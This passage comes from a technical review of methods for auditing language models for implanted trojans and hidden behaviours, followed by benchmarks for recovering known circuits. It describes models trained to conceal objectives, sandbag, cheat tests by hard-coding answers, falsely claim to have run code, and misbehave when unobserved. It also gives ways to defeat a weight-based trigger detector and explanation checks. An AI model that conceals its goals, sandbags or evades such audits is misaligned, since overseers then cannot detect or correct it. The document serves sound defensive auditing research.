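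The programme's researchers used interpretability methods to learn more about what the detectors had found. This work produced FEUD and the sparse autoencoders that failed to isolate the "playfully" trojan. The linear probes were more successful, but training one required examples of inputs that had activated the trojan, so the researchers already had to know the trigger. A buyer therefore can't use a probe in place of a detector to check whether an unfamiliar model has a trojan.

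To check that the probes weren't simply detecting the trigger's last word, the researchers added that word to the clean examples too. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, but probes a few layers later still worked, so the signal there was more than the presence of that word.

The probes' performance depended mainly on how the testers had implanted the trojan. The best probe for each trojan had an average AUC of 0.998 when the payload came immediately after the trigger in the training text, compared with 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text. It may be easier to detect that a fixed sentence is about to begin than that one will appear later.

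## Finding implanted behaviours in language models

Given enough time, an auditor can investigate every label in an image classifier's fixed list, but nobody can list in advance every hidden behaviour a language model might have, because it can write anything. It might state a false fact, show a political slant, write insecure code or habitually flatter people. BAIT avoided this difficulty by assuming that the payload was a fixed sentence. Without that assumption, the auditor has to guess both what the model does wrong and when it does it. Grading the auditor's answer is also harder, because a judge has to decide whether "the model is too agreeable" is close enough to "the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from one company".

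The auditor's one advantage is that she can question a language model. She can ask about its habits, pretend to be different people, or start a sentence and see how the model finishes it. An interpretability tool therefore has to add something to skilled questioning, as in Hubinger's version of the auditing game.

### Blind auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played the auditing game with human teams. They trained a language model to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models and to conceal this objective. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters, and their mistakes let a language model earn high scores with answers that people don't want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found the hidden objective.

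Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later examined a public replica of the model. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own habits. The team trained one adapter on about 600 models with known behaviours, then attached it to models not used in its training. The replica had 52 habits that exploit a reward model. In answer to 100 general questions, it described two of them without the adapter and 16 with it. Its answers never mentioned the objective behind all 52, which was to score well with a reward model. The 16 habits would give an auditor a good clue, but the auditor would still have to work out what they had in common.

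A second game was harder for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained some of ten models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, and another team tried to identify them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access (inputs and outputs only) wasn't enough. Some tools that use the models' internals, including sparse autoencoders and probes, looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that a team without that knowledge would have won the game with these tools.

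Games like these can't provide success rates, because people who have learned the answer can't play again, and four teams investigating one model, or one team investigating ten, is a very small sample. Researchers have therefore started to replace human auditors with agents, language models that carry out an investigation by themselves. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three. Anthropic reported that one uncovered a model's hidden goal and that another, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

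In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person and an auditing agent worked together to examine five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier test than the two games.

### One extra tool at a time

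Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on many more models, the 56 in AuditBench, which had learned their behaviours from either conversations or fictional documents. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set its instructions, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran 16 investigations of each target with each of 13 tool configurations, including chat alone, for a total of 11,648.

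Nine wrong guesses cost the agent nothing, so a success rate of 50% doesn't mean that an auditor could trust half of what the agent reported. The differences between tools are more informative than the rates themselves. These are the results for the black-box tools:

| Extra tool | What it adds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | The three techniques below, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
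| Petri | Summaries of 50 conversations that an automated tester held with the target | 30.9% |
| Automated prefilling | Fixes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | Makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | Makes the target continue plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The automated versions have a second model write 20 or 100 different prompts, then run the target on all of them and return the results together. The agent can supply a hint about what to explore. The same three techniques were no better than chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself, so the improvement came from generating many varied prompts.

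User sampling, which has the target model write the user's side of a conversation, can reveal a trigger. One target favoured Anthropic researchers, which an agent is unlikely to notice if it never claims to work at Anthropic, and with chat alone the agent rarely did. When user sampling was added, the target produced users who mentioned working there, much like those in its training data. The agent then posed as employees of different AI companies and compared the answers. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

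Text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of such models. This is unsurprising, because these models had been trained to continue text about their own behaviour. To teach the models to hide their behaviour, the team trained both groups to imitate evasive answers and also penalised confessions in one group. On models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and were then trained with the confession penalty, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

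### What the white-box tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that use the target's internals.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, gave little benefit on average, but one case shows how they can help. Using chat alone, an agent detected a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in eight of 16 runs. Automated text completion raised the number of successful runs to 15.

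The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. It shows which words the model ranks as likely partway through its computation. If "regulation" ranked highly while the model was answering a question about its goals, an auditor might follow that up. The logit lens provided little benefit on any group of models.

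An activation oracle is a separate language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it in plain English what the target model is representing at a particular word. Activation oracles were one of the two best white-box tools in AuditBench. They beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours and found the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 runs. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing oracles' answers are often vague and sometimes made up. It can also be hard to tell whether an answer reveals something about the model's state or only reconstructs the text the model was processing.

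Steering changes the activations while the model writes. For the "honesty" version, Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the activations at a middle layer for an honest answer and for a deceptive one, and added the difference to the activations at every word:

$$h' = h + 0.75\,(h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{deceptive}})$$

Here *h* is the target's normal activations and *h′* is the activations that replace them. The agent received both the steered answer and the ordinary one. This sharply lowered the overall success rate, to 22.3%. Another version used the difference between answers that opened like a confession and answers that opened neutrally. It was one of the two best white-box tools and beat chat alone on eight behaviours.

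The results depended on how the team had trained the target models. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger concealment training, they averaged 3.5 points below chat alone for documents and 3.8 points below for conversations. The four groups are the same size, so these gains and losses nearly cancel over all 56 models. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. The other four tools average about three points above chat alone, far less than the 16 to 22 points that the automated black-box tools gained.

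The comparison was not quite equal, though. The agent could give the automated black-box tools a hint and run them again. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned an analysis of the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not apply them to a conversation it found suspicious. None of the white-box tools helped with a behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic, perhaps because general questions about the model's goals did not activate anything related to it.

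Introspection adapters, which also require access to the weights, did better. Shenoy and colleagues gave one to the same investigator agent and measured a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, AuditBench reports 58.0% for automated text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point. The two comparisons may have used different versions of the models, since Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of theirs after finding a bug. The adapter also produces many false alarms. A model with no behaviour like those in the adapter's training set tends to report one of them anyway, and a test that allows ten guesses doesn't penalise this.

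### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools without the investigator agent, so that developing them would take fewer resources. They gave a tool's output directly to a language model and asked it to name the hidden behaviour, or asked whether individual pieces of the output pointed towards the right answer. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations for it.

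Agents often don't use a good tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. The automated version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the ordinary version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents that could dictate the first words of the target's answer often wasted the technique by choosing words that the target would probably have written anyway.

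A tool can also distract an agent from a method that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the agent found strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

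The third explanation is that an agent can have the right evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the tests' expected answers. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is a strong hint to anyone who knows the answer, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agents reported that it was flattering the user.

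When researchers test an interpretability tool, someone who knows about the cheating will naturally see the programming feature as a success for the autoencoder. But an auditor has to pick it out from many other features, most of them meaningless, and then decide what to try next. A stronger investigator might do this better than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how they present a tool's output may matter less as agents improve.

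### Reading a trigger from the weights

All the AuditBench tools require running the suspect model. The weight analysis in TrojAI mostly didn't, but it usually returned only a probability that a network had a trojan. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, which the model should ignore if it is wrong. But if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggests. The training data also paired decoy openings such as "Quartz tally:" with correct answers, so that a method couldn't succeed just by noticing unusual openings.

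The method relies on the idea that a model which has learned to watch for "ledger" must process that token differently from before. Let Δ*W* be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted model, and let *x<sub>k</sub>* be the input that this matrix normally receives when the model reads token *k*. Khilar measures *x<sub>k</sub>* in the original base model, which is safe to run. The size of the change for that token is

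$$s(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert$$

averaged over the matrices that read the input at that point in the network. Unfortunately, *s* alone is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model changes some tokens much more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for differences between several clean fine-tuned models and measures how unusual the suspect's score is:

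$$z(k)=\frac{s(k)-\mu(k)}{\sigma(k)}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspect and averages 19 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" scores 6 and averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. "The" has the larger raw score but a *z* of only 0.5, whereas "ledger" has a *z* of 8. The method takes each token's highest *z* across the early layers and reports the top token, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

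Khilar fixed the procedure before running the final tests. On 14 ordinary trojaned models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger phrase every time. For SmolLM2, the method chose from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The 14 models were trained with different random seeds but had only six different trigger phrases among them, so the result is less broad than it may sound. A token from the trigger is still much more specific than a probability. An auditor who gets "ledger" can try phrases that contain it and see what the model does. She would need to do this anyway, because the method doesn't reveal the payload.

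The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it, plus one more for comparison. The clean models don't have to be trained on the same task, and the auditor needs no trojaned examples. But an attacker who understands the method can defeat it. In one attack, Khilar trained the trojan without changing the first 13 layers, then added plausible changes to them. The method failed on all 16 of these models. The trojan still worked every time when the added changes were random noise. In a second attack, Khilar penalised high scores on the trigger during training. The method failed at every penalty strength, and the models lost no attack success rate or clean accuracy. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in each of these models, so a list of ten candidates might have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false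 alarms such a list would cause.

Even without such an attacker, the evidence covers only one artificial task and models of up to 0.5 billion weights. AuditBench's main models are about 140 times as large, and many of their behaviours depend on a subject or situation instead of a fixed phrase. Khilar also found that the method does not locate the trojan. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

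### When the stated reason doesn't fit the answer

Some language models classify text and give a reason for each label, so an auditor can also check the reasons for signs of a trojan. If an attacker poisons only the labels, the trojaned classifier might label a scathing film review "positive" and justify this with praise that appears nowhere in the review.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, measured this mismatch with a deliberately simple score. The less the words of the model's short explanation overlap with those of the input, the more suspicious the answer. The auditor needs no access to the weights, only the classifier's output on 256 clean examples, which is used to set a threshold that should reject about 5% of clean inputs. Liu and Zou tested the score on two models, five datasets and four kinds of trojan. In 39 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 10% of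 the triggered inputs both received the attacker's label and escaped rejection, and in the other, about half did.

They then used a dataset of news stories to train the trojaned models to give plausible explanations along with the wrong labels. With a threshold meant to reject 10% of clean inputs, between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs now got through. A more elaborate check asks the model to quote its evidence, then tests whether it gives the same label when it sees only the quotation, or only other parts of the story. This lowered the range to between 46% and 63%, which is still far too high for an automatic filter. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". The check can flag a suspicious input without identifying the trigger, and a model's plausible explanation is very weak evidence that it has no trojan.

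### Do interpretability tools add anything to prompting?

AuditBench suggests that an auditor with limited time should generate many varied prompts before looking at activations. Current interpretability tools may therefore add little, and a study of behaviours that nobody implanted supports this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary models and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that generates random numbers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

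They then gave another language model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions. The result was the same for Haiku 4.5 and for stronger models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), so a weak investigator does not explain it. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that such tools provide no clear gains to agents, but it relies on this same study.

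Karvonen and colleagues think white-box tools can find implanted behaviours more easily than natural mistakes. For instance, fine-tuning a model to keep a secret word can leave that word active in the model even when the conversation is unrelated to it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt and doesn't look out of place there. If they are right, the white-box tools had an advantage in AuditBench and still did worse than prompting.

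The tests probably also favour prompting. Testers normally use prompts to confirm that a model organism shows its behaviour, so behaviours that no reasonable prompt would reveal are unlikely to be included in a benchmark. Some of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, and the agent found them reliably without any extra tool. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the more often their models with medical biases mentioned the bias in their own words, the more often an agent limited to prompting identified it, with a correlation of 0.79. White-box tools all helped with finding the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find.

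This can also make interpretability tools look better than they are. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that controls whether models explain themselves truthfully, notes that a white-box tool may seem to help only because it draws out something that better questions would also have revealed. When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. A fair test of what access to a model's internals adds therefore requires models that won't reveal the behaviour in conversation.

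In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models like this. Each misbehaves only when its instructions say that nobody will review its answers. One, for example, then stops warning users about obvious dangers. None of the ten prompting attacks the team tried could distinguish these models from controls without the behaviour. The team then fine-tuned each model and its control on examples that openly show the behaviour, letting only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights change. With 5% of the weights, every model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control did. If too few weights could change, neither learned anything, and if all of them could, the difference mostly disappeared.

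The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were made from, using examples merely related to the hidden behaviour. It worked on a natural fault in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as well. This publicly available model sometimes claims to have run code that it has not, but Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this. After fine-tuning with 5% of the weights, its score for this behaviour was 64% of the score after full fine-tuning. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

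So access to the weights can expose some hidden behaviours that a reasonable set of prompts can't. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour, since she needs examples of it, and she doesn't learn what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. Their ten attacks were also much less thorough than AuditBench's automated prompting, which might have found the instruction that nobody was checking.

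## Networks whose inner algorithm is known in advance

To edit out a trojan, an engineer needs to know which components produce it, but the tester usually knows only the trigger and the payload. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, which many different mechanisms can produce.

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might add *a* and *b* first and then add *c*, or it might add all three in one step. Both methods always give the right total, so the network's outputs don't show which one it uses. If an interpretability tool reports that some component computes *a* + *b*, the tester can't tell whether that is right.

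Some benchmarks specify a network's mechanism as well as its behaviour. The tester chooses the circuit, which is the set of components and connections that carry out a task, before the network exists.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to build a network with a known algorithm is to calculate its weights from a program, without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers. The two main kinds of component in a transformer are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which do calculations at each position separately. Both read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position that passes from layer to layer.

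One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr turns this into a network in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with an arrow from each operation to the operations that use its result.
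2. It lists the values that each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation separately. Marking a letter involves only one position, so that operation becomes an MLP. Averaging combines several positions, so it becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each result is ready before another component needs it.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
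6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The tester knows what every number in the finished network is for. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Two of the four layers do nothing and exist only because the design alternates between attention and MLP layers.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, which makes it very different from a network that learns from data. A tool that only looked for nonzero weights might find the circuit in a Tracr network but would be useless on an ordinary one.

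Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream, training only the matrix that does the compression. The fraction program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A network compiled to sort numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but even this small amount of training meant that the known algorithm no longer described it correctly. Its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 with the original's (1 would be a perfect match). The original represented each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity.

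### Training chosen parts to play chosen roles

InterpBench has 86 small transformers that implement known algorithms but get their weights from training. For 85 of them, the algorithm comes from a program compiled with Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2, an early language model, for indirect object identification (IOI). This task involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

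The method relies on swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the tester wants a network that computes *a* + *b* + *c* by adding *a* and *b* first, and chooses one attention head to hold that partial sum. She runs the network on 5, 1 and 7 and records the head's activations. Then she runs it on 2, 3 and 4, but replaces the head's activations with the recorded ones. In the intended algorithm, this changes the partial sum from 5 to 6, so the output should be 10 instead of 9. If the network outputs something else, it isn't using the head as intended, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

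Gupta and colleagues train each network to meet three requirements at once. It must answer ordinary inputs correctly. Swapping a component that has a role in the algorithm must change the output exactly as it would in the algorithm, and swapping a component without a role must not change the output. Earlier work left out the third requirement, and Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without it did some of the calculation in components that were supposed to have no role. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed every swap test on the validation data.

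They then checked the circuits with other kinds of ablation. When they replaced a component's activations with their average, only components in the circuit affected the output. When they used zeros instead, some idle components also affected it. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers distrust zero ablation. The result may also have a harmless explanation, since the training allows an idle component to add the same constant to every output, and zero ablation removes that constant.

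Each InterpBench network performs only one task, whereas the neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained transformers in which several known circuits share an MLP. A label at the start of the input selects the task, such as checking whether brackets balance or removing repeated letters. They hoped the shared neurons would take on several roles, but did not get as far as testing this. They noticed that when a sparse autoencoder doesn't produce the expected features on such a network, it is unclear whether the autoencoder has failed or the training has not put the circuit where it was meant to go. They also reviewed the InterpBench tasks then public and found that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation.

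### Marking a recovered circuit

Suppose a network has 50 connections between its components and the tester built its circuit from five of them. A tool returns eight connections, and four of these are right. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct connections returned}}{\text{all connections returned}}=\frac{4}{8}=50\%$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct connections returned}}{\text{all connections in the circuit}}=\frac{4}{5}=80\%$$

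Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The tool classifies 45 of the 50 connections correctly, or 90%, but a tool that returned no connections would also score 90%.

Suppose the circuit carries a trojan and an engineer disables every connection the tool returned. The four wrong connections may serve another function of the network, so disabling them could damage its ordinary behaviour. The engineer would probably notice this damage as a fall in clean accuracy. The trojan may still work through the connection the tool missed, and if it survives for only some inputs, it is easier to overlook than the damage.

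*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran three methods on InterpBench, and between 72% and 81% of the mistakes were missed connections rather than wrongly included ones. One method missed an average of 1.65 connections per network and wrongly included 0.54. Someone editing a network with these circuits would be more likely to leave part of the mechanism in place than to remove something unrelated.

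The balance depends on how many connections a tool returns, so Gupta and colleagues scored the whole ranking with the AUC, which here measures how well the ranking separates connections in the circuit from those outside it. They compared five methods. ACDC replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from another input, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these replacements at once. A variant called EAP-IG improves the estimate by repeating the gradient calculation at several points between the two inputs.

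ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components can be switched off (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown which of those two methods was better. Ordinary EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, which may partly explain this result. The gradients were possibly small because the networks had been trained to pass every swap test.

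### When nobody knows the true circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of comparison to ordinary language models, with two tracks, four tasks and five models. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Four of the models are publicly available, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The team trained the fifth, a small network, as in InterpBench, so its circuit is known and they could calculate an AUC.

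For the other four, the circuit track measures faithfulness, or how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. The tester keeps the circuit *C* and replaces everything outside it with activations from a related input that has a different answer. If *m* measures how strongly the network prefers the correct answer to that other answer, then

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

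where *N* is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If the whole network scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and the circuit 2, then *f* is 6/8, or 0.75. Since a larger circuit usually does better, Mueller and colleagues calculate *f* for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and combine the results into two scores:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

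*C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit with a fraction *k* of the connections. CMD is zero if the circuit behaves like the full model at every size. CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1 because leaving out components that work against the right answer can make a circuit do better than the full model.

These are some of the results for IOI:

| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD (lower is better) |
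|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the "inputs" version of EAP-IG is best on average. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 but ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. The team had given it fewer examples because it is slow, and it also can't detect effects that appear only when several connections change together. The two scores come from different networks, so they don't contradict each other, but a good faithfulness score on one network evidently doesn't guarantee that a method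 will find the right connections in another.

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found the activations that represent the carry, swapping them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The most successful method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activations to swap by training on examples of such swaps. When the quantity was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, it produced the expected output in 79% of swaps in Gemma-2, averaged over layers, compared with 56% for ordinary neurons and 48% for sparse autoencoder features.

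Every method performed at chance on the carry in Gemma-2 and had only slight success in Llama-3.1. The methods may have missed the carry, or the models may add numbers without carrying. Nobody knows which algorithm the models use, so the test results don't show which explanation is right.

Researchers have since improved on MIB's first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with ten new methods. One team averaged the rankings of several existing methods and scored a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG (inputs). But none of the new circuit methods has a published score on the known circuit, so the reported improvement is only in faithfulness.

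In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used known circuits to test the faithfulness metric itself. They took ten circuits from InterpBench and four that people had found in pretrained language models, and made variants of the same size by swapping some components. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the more faithful one also matched the whole model's answers more often on new prompts. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the more faithful variant matched less often in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. For circuits that four automated methods found in the pretrained models, the range was 13.2% to 24.4%.

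Most of those mistakes reduced agreement by only one or two percentage points on average. Replacing activations with zeros was much riskier. In one InterpBench network, the score then ranked a variant above the true circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, and those variants agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replacement changing the inputs that the circuit receives. When they restored some of the original signals, the wrong ranking reversed in 96 of 100 selected cases. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which makes success easier, but each reversal also had to hold on new prompts.

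Even a circuit that reproduces every answer may not be the one the network uses. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), three methods achieved perfect patching scores on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 but recovered only 60% to 67% of the 15 attention heads in the published circuit. That circuit was itself found by investigating the network, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in the published circuit, a possibility that testing on a network with a built circuit would rule out.

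### A known rule in a real language model

*Pando* uses a real language model, Gemma-2 2B, and specifies the rule that the model follows but not the components that carry it out. Each scenario has ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on fields such as its colour and horsepower. In another, it decides whether to violate a safety policy based on fields that include the level of oversight.

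The tester draws a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, the tree might first check whether logging is off and then whether the risk is above 70. She fine-tunes the model on 100,000 examples and keeps it if it follows the tree at least 95% of the time. Some models also learn to state the true rule, some learn to state a false rule based on other fields, and some learn no explanation. There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

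An agent then sees ten inputs with the model's decisions, usually together with the output of one tool, and writes down what it thinks the rule is. Another language model applies this rule to 90 new inputs. The Pando team tested 18 versions of the agent, and Wang and colleagues later ran nine tools on retrained copies of 80 of the models. These are some of the original results, as the share of new decisions predicted correctly:

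| What the agent has besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
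| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP and plain gradients, which both estimate how much each field influenced the decision, were the only internal tools that reliably helped. However, a simple program with no access to the network scored 77.1% on the models without explanations by taking a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. Its design used the fact that the rule was a tree, which gave it an advantage.

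A rule with only one field, such as "yes if logging is off", is much like a trojan with a single trigger, and agents without any tool predicted 94.4% of those decisions. A tree with four fields has 16 branches, so ten examples can't cover them all, and the agents' scores fell to between 57% and 61%. The tools help more with identifying the fields than with working out the full rule. The Pando team measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall:

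$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The tool that returned eight connections would have an F1 of 62%. For the fields in the rule, agents with RelP averaged 78.4% on models without explanations, while agents with no tool averaged 61.6%.

In the car scenario, whether a field was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. The tool could show that the model was processing the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

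The Pando team doesn't claim that the models store their rules as trees. Pando can therefore score a predicted decision or a list of fields, but it has no ground truth for scoring a list of neurons or connections.

### Exactness against realism

In these benchmarks, the more exactly a tester fixes the mechanism, the less the network resembles one that was trained normally. Tracr specifies every weight, and the result looks nothing like a trained network. InterpBench fixes the role of each attention head and MLP, but training determines how each one performs that role. With Pando, the tester knows only the rule, and with the pretrained models in MIB, she knows even less about the method.

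Gupta and colleagues reply that semi-synthetic networks narrow the gap. In the example they examined, the weights of an InterpBench network were distributed much like those of a normally trained one. They also used ACDC to choose components to remove from compiled, semi-synthetic and normally trained versions of each network. The accuracy of the semi-synthetic version followed that of the normally trained one more closely than the compiled version's did.

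That is good evidence that InterpBench is a better test than Tracr alone, but its networks are still very different from pretrained models. They are tiny, and their unusually small gradients could unfairly disadvantage some methods. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of automatically found circuits, choosing between them by faithfulness gave the wrong answer in 18.0% of pairs for pretrained models and 8.7% for InterpBench, although the tasks also differed.

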